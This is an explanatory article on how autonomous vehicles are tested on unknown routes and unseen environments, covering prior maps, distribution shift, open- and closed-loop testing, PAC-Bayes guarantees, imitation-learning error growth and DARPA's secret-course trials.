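# Testing autonomous driving on unknown routes and in unseen environments

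## What it means for a route to be unknown

An autonomous vehicle is one whose computers steer, brake and accelerate without a human driver. Engineers, race organisers and regulators test such vehicles on unknown routes because success on a known route could come from driving skill or from what the vehicle or its builders already knew about the course. A route is the path a vehicle must follow from start to finish. The environment is everything outside the vehicle that affects its driving, including road layout, objects, other road users, weather and light. An environment is unseen when neither the system's training data nor its engineers' preparation included it.

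Suppose two cars complete the same loop of a test track in the same time. One runs Apollo 1.0, an early release of the Chinese company Baidu's open-source driving software. A human drives the loop once while the software records the path and speed, and the car then replays both using satellite positioning. It cannot perceive nearby obstacles, and it works only on enclosed, flat ground. The other car has no recording, so it finds the edges of the track with cameras and a laser scanner and works out where to steer as it goes. Finishing time depends only on path and speed, which can be the same for both cars, so it cannot show which one is replaying a recording. Smoothness and distance from the centre of the track cannot show this either. Placing a box on the track, or using a track that neither car had driven, would reveal the difference.

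A route can be unknown on a car's first lap and known on its second. *Autonomous Driving System Design for Formula Student Driverless Racecar*, a 2018 paper, describes a test in which a student racing car drives two laps between cones with no prior data about the track. On the first lap, the car detects the cones and plans its path as it drives. On the second, it mainly follows the path it recorded on the first, using satellite and inertial positioning, and keeps live planning as a backup for bad satellite data. Only the first lap therefore tests whether the car can work out an unfamiliar track from what it detects.

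### The parts of a driving system

Knowledge of a route can sit in several parts of a vehicle's software. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the traditional modular design, in which perception turns sensor data into objects and drivable areas. Localisation estimates where the vehicle is, usually against a map. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) reports that the robot car of the same name, with which Stanford University won a 2005 desert race, ran about 30 modules in parallel, with information flowing one way from sensors to actuators. Engineers can inspect each module's output and often find the one that failed. But an error in one module affects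 those that depend on it, so if perception misses a cyclist, prediction cannot forecast where the cyclist will go.

An end-to-end model is a learned model that turns sensor data into a driving plan or controls. Some early models were close to black boxes with no internal parts, but *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts many systems with internal maps and lists of objects as end-to-end, provided that training shapes those parts to serve the final plan. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) uses the term "modular end-to-end" for systems such as UniAD, which keep perception, prediction and planning as recognisable stages but optimise them together.

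A tester can withhold much of what a modular system stores about a particular place, because it is in a map file. An end-to-end model may retain traces of a district in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the tester cannot temporarily remove those. The tester instead has to find a place missing from the training data, which requires knowing what the data contained. Learned perception modules create some of the same difficulty in modular systems.

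A prior map is a detailed map of a place made before the vehicle drives there autonomously. Waymo (2020), Alphabet's robotaxi company, described how its staff make one: they drive sensor-equipped cars down each street, scan it with lidar (laser ranging), and process the scans into a map with speed limits, lane lines and traffic signals. Nearly every part of the system benefits:

- Localisation can match sensor readings against the map, which helps in tunnels and between tall buildings, where satellite positioning struggles.
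- Perception can concentrate on moving objects, because the map already contains the permanent ones.
- Prediction can use the fact that a car on a side street faces a stop sign, or that a roller shutter hides a real driveway.
- Planning gets local rules, such as San Francisco's 10 mph limit for passing a bus stopped near certain boarding zones.

Knowing the route helps control less directly, by providing the road's shape beyond the sensors' range. Kabzan, Valls and colleagues (2019) estimated in *AMZ Driverless* that their racing car needed the track's shape at least two seconds ahead to reach its full potential. At 80 km/h, that is more than 40 metres, which is further than its sensors could detect.

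### Degrees of prior knowledge

"Unknown" can therefore mean several things. The cases below run roughly from the most preparation to the least.

- The vehicle has rehearsed the course. Apollo's replay is the pure case. Racing teams can prepare almost as fully: in *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (2026), a Munich team describes computing its racing line and building a three-dimensional map of the track offline, so that no bend comes as a surprise.
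- The team has mapped the course, but the vehicle has not driven it autonomously. A street that Waymo's staff have scanned by hand, before the first autonomous trip, is an example.
- The team receives only waypoints shortly before the start, as in Stanley's race, where the file of coordinates, corridor widths and speed limits arrived two hours ahead.
- The place is unseen but of a familiar kind. Kabzan and colleagues' car raced on tracks whose shape it did not have in advance. The rule book nevertheless fixed the size of the cones, blue for the left edge and yellow for the right, a minimum width of three metres, and the kinds of bend to expect.
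- The place is unseen and its conditions are of an unfamiliar kind. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where vehicles, weather and road layout all differ from what its designers expected.

Engineers' preparation is easy to overlook when judging whether a route is unknown. In Los Angeles's Fashion District, Waymo's mapping crews found hundreds of mannequins outside the shops, which software could mistake for pedestrians about to cross. Waymo uses such finds to train its perception and prediction models, so the street is no longer an unseen environment, even if a car that later passes the mannequins without trouble has never driven there autonomously before.

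### New route, new place, new conditions

Claims about unfamiliar driving often conflate new routes, new places, and conditions outside the training distribution, which is the range of situations in the training data. Any one of these can occur without the other two.

Robotaxis often drive new routes on familiar streets. Waymo's cars plan each trip over roads already in the company's maps, but a passenger's trip can combine those roads in an order that no car has driven before. A company could therefore report thousands of new routes even if its cars had never left the area it had mapped.

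A new place usually means a new route, so separating the two takes a contrived example. A quarry owner could survey a path along a dry gravel road and send the coordinates to a team well in advance. The team's vehicle has trained on many gravel roads, but never on this one. Only the place is new in this case, because the team knows the route to the centimetre and the conditions are ordinary.

Floodwater is the clearest case of new conditions on a familiar street. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, and the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) linked the recall to severe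 weather in San Antonio. The car's perception worked at least in part, and the mistake was to keep driving. The filing does not describe the training data, so it is unclear whether flooded roads were strictly outside the training distribution. The problem continued after the recall. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that a November storm left several cars unable to get through flooded streets in the city, which Waymo was already mapping in 2020.

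Waymo's first remedy in April was to narrow the conditions in which its cars drove, through weather controls and changes to the maps. This shrank the cars' operational design domain, the places and conditions in which a system is designed to drive. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) uses a definition from the engineering body SAE International, which allows for limits on weather, geography and time of day, and for road or traffic features that must be present or absent. ASAM, a standards organisation, gives two examples: a slow shuttle on predefined urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system for four-lane divided roads in dry weather only. Under the international specification in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, only a level 5 system, the highest level of automation, has an unlimited domain.

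The designer declares the domain, while the training distribution depends on the data, so the two can differ. For example, flooded fast roads may have been inside Waymo's declared domain before 20 April but scarce in its data. The difference matters for a test because a failure breaks the maker's promise only if it happens inside the domain.

### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a system's training data and those it meets. In symbols, let x be what the sensors deliver and y the right response. The training data come from a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

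p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

Here p(x) is how often each scene x occurs, and p(y | x) describes which response y is right for that scene. If p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same, statisticians call the change covariate shift. If p(y | x) changes, the same scene calls for a different response, which is one common meaning of concept shift. Test conditions are in-distribution when they fall within the range of the training data and out-of-distribution when they fall outside it. Nobody has a complete description of the distribution of street scenes, so where that range ends is partly a judgement.

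In the simplest case, a route is unknown because its appearance has changed. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats changes in lighting and weather as covariate shift. A street has the same lanes and rules at dusk as at noon, so the change in light mainly affects perception. Snow hides the lane lines, but it also lengthens the braking distance, which changes how the car should respond.

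*Fail2Drive* (2026), a set of simulated test routes, tests geometric and behavioural changes as well as visual ones. Geometric changes, meaning changes in layout, can occur on roads that are already in a vehicle's map. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in six events in April 2026, and in May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area passed between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo had written in 2020 that its perception system could recognise a construction zone missing from the map and adjust. Its remedy combined software that recognises such zones better with operational changes that identify planned ones in advance. If a car later stays out of a construction zone, that outcome alone will not show whether the car drove better or was better prepared.

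Differences in how other road users behave affect prediction most. Drivers in one city may leave smaller gaps, or edge into a junction where drivers elsewhere would wait. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) lists such interaction patterns, along with road geometry and traffic rules, as the main differences between cities.

Traffic rules can also differ between places. A driver facing a red light and an empty junction may turn right in most of the United States, but generally not in New York City. The camera image can be the same in both places, so better perception will not solve the problem. The vehicle needs to get the rule from a map, a sign or its engineers. *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (2025) argues that generalisation, meaning steady performance across different conditions, is sometimes the wrong goal because different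 places may call for different behaviour. A fair test on an unknown route can therefore let a team learn the local traffic code in advance without revealing the streets.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares the system's output with a recording, without letting the output affect what follows. The system receives sensor data from a drive by a human and proposes a path, and the tester measures how far that path lies from the human's. A common score is the average displacement error,

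ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖,

where p̂ₜ is the planned position at time step t, pₜ is the recorded one, and T is the number of steps. In a closed-loop test the system's actions change what it sees next, either in a simulator or on a real road.

Suppose a steering fault makes a system drift ten centimetres to the right every second. In an open-loop test, each new frame comes from the human's drive in the middle of the lane, so the error resets and the score stays good. In a closed-loop test, the drift accumulates. A 1.9-metre-wide car centred in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres on each side, so it reaches the line after eight seconds. By then its camera has a view that careful human drivers seldom produce, so the system has caused its own distribution shift, even if the road is familiar.

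Guan and colleagues give further reasons why open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree. Open-loop scores often penalise a path that differs from the human's but is just as safe, and other road users in a recording do not react to what the model does. A model can also score well through a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not the reason the action is right. Closed-loop tests also have weaknesses, since simulated results depend on the simulator's physics and the details of the vehicle's controller. Tests such as NAVSIM fall between the two. NAVSIM scores a planned path for safety and progress against real recordings, but the surrounding traffic still does not respond.

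In a closed-loop test, the car's steering determines where it goes next, but knowing the course is still an advantage. Apollo's car would pass such a test on its recorded route. To reveal that it relies on the recording, the tester has to change the route or put an obstacle in the way.

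## What theory says a pass on an unseen route shows

The argument for testing on unseen routes concerns a vehicle's policy, the rule that turns its sensor readings into steering, throttle and brake commands.

1. If engineers know the course before the test, they can build a policy that replays a recorded drive of it, as Apollo 1.0 does.
2. If nothing on the course changes, the replay will finish it.
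3. As with the two cars on the test track, the replay can score as well as a vehicle that finds its own way.
4. A pass on a known, fixed course is therefore compatible with replay.
5. If the tester freezes the system first and draws the course afterwards, the system cannot contain a recording of that course. Replaying some other course would take the vehicle off the road at the first bend that differs.
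6. A pass on the new course therefore rules out replay, barring luck.

The freeze in step 5 has to cover maps and settings as well as learned weights. Otherwise, an engineer with access to the route for an evening could add a hand-made map of it, and step 5 would no longer hold.

Atari games illustrate steps 2 to 4. In the original version of the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard set of these games for testing learning programs, the same button presses always led to the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) compared ordinary learning methods in five games with the Brute, a program that memorises sequences of presses. Scores in the fixed games did not reliably distinguish the learning methods from the Brute. The remedy was to add "sticky actions", which disrupt a memorised sequence by making the game repeat the previous press instead of the new one with a set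 probability. *Dopamine* (2018) found that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of learned agents too, but left the stronger of two agents ahead.

Random disturbances of this kind would not reveal that Apollo's car is replaying a recording. The car replays a path rather than a list of commands, so after a nudge it would steer back to the recorded line.

Step 6 also rules out only one explanation for a pass. A vehicle could still rely on a shortcut that works on every course in the test, and a single pass gives almost no information about how often the vehicle would fail.

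### Why routes count and laps do not

A failure rate on new courses is an average, so it needs a definition of what it averages over. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, define the expected cost of a policy as

C_D(π) = 𝔼_{E∼D}[C(r_π; E)]

- π is the policy.
- E is one environment, such as a particular route with its traffic, weather and light.
- D is the distribution of environments, and E∼D means that E is a random draw from it.
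- r_π is the rollout, the sequence of states and commands that results when π drives in E.
- C is the cost of that run, between 0 and 1.
- 𝔼 is the average over everything D can produce, weighted by how often it does so.

If a failed run has cost 1 and a successful run has cost 0, C_D(π) is the probability that the vehicle fails on a new route drawn from D. A tester can define D and draw from it without describing every street, for example by picking random pairs of addresses in a county. A test on a fixed course measures the cost for a single E that the engineers already knew.

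Suppose the vehicle completes n independently drawn routes without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent routes, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

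For large n the bound is close to 3/n. A single failure in 20 routes raises it from 13.9% to 21.6%.

If the laps are independent, a thousand clean laps of one course would put the failure rate per lap on that course below about 0.3%. But every lap used the same environment E, so n is still 1 for the failure rate on new courses, and the upper bound on that rate is still 95%.

If the results of two runs on the same route have correlation ρ, then k runs on each of m routes carry about as much information as mk/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent runs. With ten runs on each of 20 routes, the 200 runs carry about as much information as 36 independent runs if ρ = 0.5, and as 20 if ρ = 1. A tester cannot estimate ρ from runs on only one route.

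Different routes can also be too similar to count as independent draws. Twenty routes through one suburb on one wet afternoon have the same weather and probably the same style of road marking, so they count as fewer than 20 draws if D covers a whole country and year. Making a route longer doesn't add to n either. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) makes a similar point about training data. A longer demonstration contains more steps, but the steps depend on one another, so the standard bound on a learner's error improves with the number of demonstrations and not with their length.

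Independent real courses are expensive, which is one reason to use simulators such as MetaDrive. In these, researchers can generate road layouts at random and plot success on new maps against the number of training maps.

### Counting miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, applied the same formula to miles. If R is the probability of getting through a mile without a failure, the number of failure-free miles needed for 95% confidence is

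n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show that autonomous vehicles do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night about 12.5 years. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that autonomous vehicles do no worse on injuries.

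Fleets have grown since 2016, so distance alone is now a much smaller obstacle. The 3,791 cars in Waymo's flooding recall, driven at the same speed around the clock, would cover 275 million miles in about four months and 8.8 billion in under eleven years.

The assumptions matter more for unseen routes. The formula treats every mile as an independent trial with the same chance of failure, so a million miles on ten streets count as much as a million miles across a continent. It also assumes that the software doesn't change. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known exactly, and it is a national average that includes motorcycles and every kind of road. A company that applied its mileage to a city where its cars had never driven would have to assume that miles there resemble the miles already driven, which is what a test on unseen routes is supposed to check.

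### A guarantee from the training environments

Engineers can't train on routes they hold out for testing. Majumdar and colleagues instead use PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") to derive a guarantee about new environments from the training environments.

The engineer begins with a prior P₀, a probability distribution over policies, and fixes it before seeing any training environment. Training then produces a new distribution P, from which the robot draws the policy it will use. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of N training environments,

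C_D(P) ≤ C_S(P) + √[ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ]

The left side is the expected cost in new environments, and C_S(P) is the average cost in the training environments. The square root is a penalty for complexity. It depends mainly on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far training has moved P from the prior. A policy that replayed a thousand memorised courses would have a very low training cost, but the penalty would be large because P would have to move a long way from a prior that the engineer fixed without knowing those courses.

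If the engineer chooses among 50 policies and gives each the same weight in the prior, the KL term cannot exceed ln 50, about 3.9. With δ = 0.01, the penalty is then at most 24 percentage points for 100 training environments, 8 for 1,000 and 2.6 for 10,000.

Majumdar and colleagues tested this case in simulation. A wheeled robot drove at 2.5 metres per second into a ten-metre square containing 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. All 50 policies turned the robot away from nearby obstacles, but each weighted the depth sensor's readings differently. A run failed if the robot hit anything within five seconds. A tighter version of the inequality guaranteed a success rate of 82.2% from 100 training environments, 87.9% from 1,000 and 90.4% from 10,000. In 100,000 new environments, the measured rate was between 91% and 92% in all three cases. The guarantees therefore held, and the one from 1,000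 environments was only about three points below the measured rate. The gap was wider for a robot arm that used a neural network to grasp objects. The guaranteed success rate from 2,000 training objects was 70.6%, and the measured rate on 1,000 new objects was 82.0%.

The same team then flew a 75-gram drone among large cylinders in a netted area. After training in 1,000 simulated environments, the guaranteed success rate was 88.6%, and the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. With so few flights, the exact 95% confidence interval is roughly 68% to 99%, so the result is also compatible with a true success rate of 70%. The drone had no sensor that could detect obstacles. Motion-capture cameras tracked the drone and the cylinders, and a computer calculated what an onboard depth sensor would have measured. The flights therefore tested steering but not perception. Strictly, the guarantee applies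 to environments generated by the simulator, and it extends to the real flights only to the extent that the simulator matched the drone.

A guarantee of 88.6% still allows about one crash in nine flights, a rate far too high for a road vehicle. Even so, *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) describes PAC-Bayes bounds as increasingly common in robot learning, and *PAC-DP* (2026) uses one to train a robot arm to imitate demonstrations. Majumdar and colleagues get independent samples by treating each whole environment as one sample. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, often produces one long stream of related steps instead. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound that allows for this dependence.

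### When the test environments come from elsewhere

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that PAC-Bayes bounds hold for any distribution, assuming only that the samples are drawn independently from it. If the test environments come from another distribution D′, that assumption fails and the basic inequality puts no limit on the cost. A robot trained among thin posts might crash every time among wide ones, and another ten thousand environments with thin posts would not reveal this. The simple bound for n routes and methods for estimating the share of scenario types missing from a driving log have the same weakness.

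Majumdar and colleagues extend their result to cases where D′ is close to D. If the KL divergence between them is at most B, then

C_{D′}(P) ≤ B + ln[ (1/N) Σᵢ 𝔼_{π∼P}[e^{C(r_π; Eᵢ)}] + (e − 1) × penalty ]

where the penalty is the square root from the earlier inequality. To test the extension, they trained the simulated robot among obstacles that tended to be narrow and tested it among wider ones. The average radius differed by 0.11 metres, or 41% of the robot's own radius, which gave B = 0.0819. With 5,000 training environments the guarantee was 80.3%, and the measured success rate on the wider obstacles was about 91.8%. On the original distribution, the ordinary bound gave 93.0% for the same number of environments, so insurance against the shift cost about 13 points.

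The experimenters could calculate B because they had written both distributions. Nobody can calculate it for the streets of two cities. The divergence is also infinite if D′ can produce an environment that D never produces. The extension therefore covers familiar things in new proportions, such as more wide obstacles and fewer narrow ones, but not a kind of obstacle that was absent from D.

Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, object that this allowance for shift is a constant, the same for a robust policy as for a fragile one. They measure the shift by Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance can stay finite even when the new conditions never occurred in training. Their allowance is L(K) × ρ, where ρ is the largest distance considered and L(K) is how sharply the cost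 of controller K can change when a disturbance changes. A controller with a smaller L(K) therefore gets a better guarantee. So far they have worked this out in detail only for linear systems, which do not include a car steering by camera through traffic, and someone still has to choose ρ.

### How small errors grow on a long trip

A vehicle can also leave its training distribution through its own mistakes, as the drifting car in the previous section did. Many driving models learn by behaviour cloning, or copying an expert's actions from recordings. Let ε be the probability, at any one step, that the model chooses differently from the expert in situations the expert reached. An open-loop test can estimate ε. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that when the model drives by itself, its total error can grow with the square of the trip's length.

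*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the reasoning. The probability that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case the vehicle is then completely lost and pays a cost of 1 for every step that remains. On a trip of T steps, the expected cost is

Σₜ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) (T − t + 1) ≤ ε T(T + 1)/2

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make an error, and the other from the number of remaining steps that the error can affect.

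A model that makes one decision a second and errs once in 10,000 decisions would lose an expected 0.5 steps on a trip of 100 seconds and 48 steps on a trip of 1,000 seconds, about 17 minutes. The second trip is ten times as long but has about 96 times the expected loss. If an expert corrected the car after every error, the expected losses would be 0.01 and 0.1 steps. An open-loop test would give the same error rate ε for both trips, so it could not reveal the difference. Test routes also need to be as long as the trips in the claim, because passing 20 two-minute routes is weak evidence about 20-minute trips.

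This is a worst case, and later theory finds slower error growth under some conditions and faster growth under others. Foster and colleagues show that the error from cloning can be limited to linear growth with the length of the trip. Their conditions include a deterministic expert, a single policy that applies at every step, and a training score based on the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the expert's action. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reply that such results depend on matching the expert's actions exactly most of the time, which is feasible when choosing between a few buttons but not when choosing a steering angle. They prove that with continuous actions, the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances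 die away by themselves. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of situations avoid this, and in their simulations committing to several actions at a time also helped.

Steering is a continuous action, so the second result seems more relevant to cars. How close a particular car comes to the worst case depends on whether it can recover from a small error, which we cannot determine from theory alone.

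### Training on the learner's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's drives. It then drives by itself, and the expert records what they would have done in the situations it reached. The engineers add these examples to the training data, retrain the learner and repeat.

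The extra cost is then at most uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations the learner reaches, and u is the most that a single error can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always recover with five lost steps, u is 5, and the 1,000-second trip above loses at most 0.5 steps instead of 48, if DAgger achieves the same ε. If an error is irrecoverable, u grows with T and the advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case no algorithm avoids the quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert.

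Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. With ordinary cloning, extra laps by the human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. DAgger added one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell. The experiment is good evidence that DAgger teaches recovery, but it used only one track, so it doesn't show how well the kart would drive on a new one.

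An expert has to label the learner's mistakes, and *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) points out that doing this manually limits how far the method can scale. Driving researchers often use a simulator instead, where an automated expert has access to the exact positions of other cars. In *RoG-DAgger* (2026), Zhong, Sicking and colleagues retrained a driving model called SimLingo this way. SimLingo's original data contained few near-collisions, although the model often met them when it drove by itself. Retraining raised its driving score on long routes from 22 to 44, and its success rate on Fail2Drive's out-of-distribution routes from 55% to 66%.

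*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often one driving model's plan strayed from a human driver's path, using simulators built from recordings of real drives. When the model was placed at positions the human had reached inside junctions, its plan strayed more than about half a metre to either side of the human's path in 2–3% of frames. When the model drove on from its own positions, the figure was 12%.

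They also retrained a lane-keeping model not designed for junctions. Training on driving logs raised the share of turns it passed from 19% to 51%, and DAgger then raised it to 76%. On two other benchmarks not used in training, the two stages together raised the share from 11% to 56% and from 3% to 47%. Without the examples from the model's own mistakes, the final figures were 9 to 15 points lower. So DAgger's benefit carried over to new places, although ordinary training accounts for a good part of the gain.

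### Hard tracks, easy roads and worn-out tests

A known track can be the harder test of control. A racing car at the limit of its tyres' grip will spin after a steering error that would barely affect a slower car. On an unknown track, the car usually has to stay below that limit, as Kabzan and colleagues' estimate implies, so a test on an unknown route cannot replace a test at the limit. The argument about replay still holds, because a car that follows a racing line perfectly may be following one that its engineers computed in advance. A team that wants to claim both control at the limit and the ability to drive an unknown route therefore has to pass both tests.

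Passing unknown routes proves little if they come from easy roads, since every bound above is a statement about D. On one of the benchmarks that Gao and colleagues used, four driving models passed 87–91% of straight stretches but only 33–56% of turns. A model that passes 90% of straights and 45% of turns would score about 88% on a test where one stretch in twenty is a turn.

Even a large random sample can miss rare difficulties. If one route in 200 contains a certain kind of junction, and the vehicle fails at every such junction, it still has a 22% chance of completing 300 random routes without a failure. Testers can deliberately include hard features and count them separately, but each feature then needs its own sample. Passing twenty out of twenty such junctions only puts the failure rate at them below 13.9%.

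A secret test becomes less reliable with repeated use. One reason is leakage, since a car that has driven the course has recorded it. But even if nobody sees the course, the test can become less reliable because the results help engineers choose between versions. A system that fails on 13.9% of routes has a 5% chance of passing 20 in a row. If a company submits 20 versions that are all this bad, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 64%. If the list of versions is fixed in advance, the tester can correct for this by dividing the 5% by the number of versions. With 20 versions, this raises the upper bound on the failure rate after a perfect score from 13.9% to 25.9%. Even that correction may not be enough if engineers use each result to design the next version.

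Something like this may be happening to public benchmarks. Gao and colleagues identified five models with a "home" benchmark, one that their developers had used for training or reported results on. On average, these models passed 64% of turns on their home benchmarks and 36% on the others. Three of the five had never trained on the scenes of their home benchmark, but their developers may have picked the version that scored best there. The gap could also arise because a model suits one simulator's images or controls better than another's. On one of the three benchmarks, a model with no home benchmark passed 57% of turns, slightly more than one of the models whose home benchmark it was. The surest protection is to draw new routes for every test and move the old ones into the training data.

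## Field trials on courses kept secret

Setting new routes for every test takes land, staff and money. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has paid for such tests since the early 2000s because a military vehicle may have to cross ground that nobody on its own side has surveyed. One of the first programmes was PerceptOR (Perception for Off-Road Robotics). According to Jackel's 2004 talk *Learning Navigation and Locomotion for Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, the programme aimed to establish how well robots could navigate at the time.

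### PerceptOR: testers and operators kept apart

*The DARPA PerceptOR evaluation experiments* (Krotkov, Fish, Jackel and colleagues, 2007) describes six rounds of trials with three unusual rules. A group independent of the developers ran the trials. The developers learned little about the courses in advance and could not rehearse on them. The robots' operators could not see a course until testing on it had finished.

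Independent testers matter because developers who run their own trial may choose ground that suits their robot or find reasons to discard a bad run. The ban on rehearsal stops teams from replaying an earlier run or tuning the robot at the last minute for a particular gully. Operators must not see the course beforehand, so they know only what the robot transmits. An operator who has walked the course can steer the robot away from a ditch before its sensors detect anything, which makes the run look like the robot's success.

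The testers also measured how much data passed between operator and robot, as a rough measure of how much help the robot needed. Over the programme, the data sent to the robots per unit of distance fell by a factor of 46, and the data they sent back fell by a factor of 3. Emergency stops per kilometre fell by a factor of 22.

In all, the robots made 296 runs and covered 130 km in 110 hours, averaging about 440 metres per run and 1.2 km/h. By the end of the third phase, the most reliable system typically drove through desert at 66 cm/s, about half walking pace, and covered 90% of the distance autonomously.

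Desert was also relatively easy for the robots. Their sensors had a short range, so they drove into natural dead ends, and their scripted behaviours often could not get them out. They needed help repeatedly except on open ground and dirt roads.

Because the courses were kept secret, memorisation cannot explain the drop in emergency stops. Easier terrain might explain part of it. If every round uses new terrain, both the terrain and the software change between rounds, and either could reduce the number of stops.

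### LAGR: identical robots and a fixed baseline

DARPA's next programme, Learning Applied to Ground Vehicles (LAGR), ran from 2004 to 2008 and addressed this problem. Each of eight teams received two identical robots, about the size of a supermarket trolley, with stereo cameras, a satellite receiver and a top speed of about 3 mph. About once a month, the teams could send their software to government testers, who ran it on their own robots of the same design. The test courses were in different parts of the United States, and the teams did not know them beforehand. Scientific American's *No Directions Required* put the funding at $2 million to $3 million per team.

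Identical robots prevent a team from winning with better hardware. *DARPA project*, a post on a machine-learning blog, gives the example of a motorcycle competing against a Hummer, and adds that powerful sensors can bring equally large advantages. Sending only software also means that no engineer is on site to adjust settings to the ground, so the testers run the version that the team froze before it knew the course.

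Because the terrain changed between tests, the testers used a baseline for comparison. Every robot came with navigation software from Carnegie Mellon University, essentially the university's PerceptOR system, which the testers could run unchanged on any new course. Suppose a team's robot averages 0.3 m/s through brush in March and 0.6 m/s across a meadow in April. Its speed has doubled, but if the baseline averaged 0.2 m/s and 0.4 m/s on the same courses, the team was 1.5 times as fast as the baseline both times and has made no measurable progress.

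To stay in the programme after the first 18 months, a team had to be at least 10% faster than the baseline on average over the last three tests. All eight teams met this requirement, and some more than doubled the baseline's speed in the later tests. By the end of the programme, average autonomous speeds had roughly tripled, and the best vision systems could use visual information from up to 100 metres away.

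The tripling is better evidence of progress than PerceptOR's factor of 22 because it does not depend on the testers choosing equally hard ground each time. It still can't be converted into a failure rate for new terrain, because the testers adjusted the courses to the teams' abilities, to challenge them without overwhelming them, instead of drawing the courses from one fixed distribution. A robot that did well on these courses might have done much worse in a randomly chosen wood.

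The testers also ran each course several times to see whether the robots learned from earlier attempts. Only the first attempt was on unknown ground, as with the student racing car's two laps. Many robots had trouble using what they had learned because their satellite positions drifted, especially under trees, so an obstacle map from one run did not line up with the next. A few teams nearly eliminated the drift by estimating the robot's movement from its camera images.

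### The Grand Challenge of 2004

DARPA's Grand Challenges were races, with fewer experimental controls. Teams built their own vehicles, so differences in hardware also affected the results. DARPA kept the course secret until two hours before the start, and the rules banned all human help once the race began. Two hours was too short to survey a desert course of well over 100 miles on the ground, but long enough to load and check a file of coordinates.

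The secrecy was already in doubt in January 2004, two months before the first race. The Bureau of Land Management, the federal agency responsible for much of the desert, had put maps of all the routes under consideration on its website. Techdirt's *DARPA Grand Challenge Maps Revealed* reported that the maps were released for safety reasons and that a company was offering to scan all the routes with lasers and cameras for any team that wanted the data. Some contestants were angry, and one complained that the race was now about preprogrammed vehicles and had become pointless. DARPA's spokesperson replied that the maps showed a thousand miles or more of possible routes, so no team would know exactly where its vehicle had to go.

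The reply addresses replay of a single route, but not prior maps. A thousand miles is only about seven times the length of the 142-mile course. A team that bought a survey of all thousand miles would have had a detailed map of whichever course DARPA chose, and two hours would have been plenty of time to extract the right 142 miles. The team would have driven an unknown route through terrain it had already mapped. Some teams did work on this sort of preparation. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) lists "multiterabyte terrain data collection and planning" among the competition's noteworthy technologies, along with techniques for recording and playing back routes.

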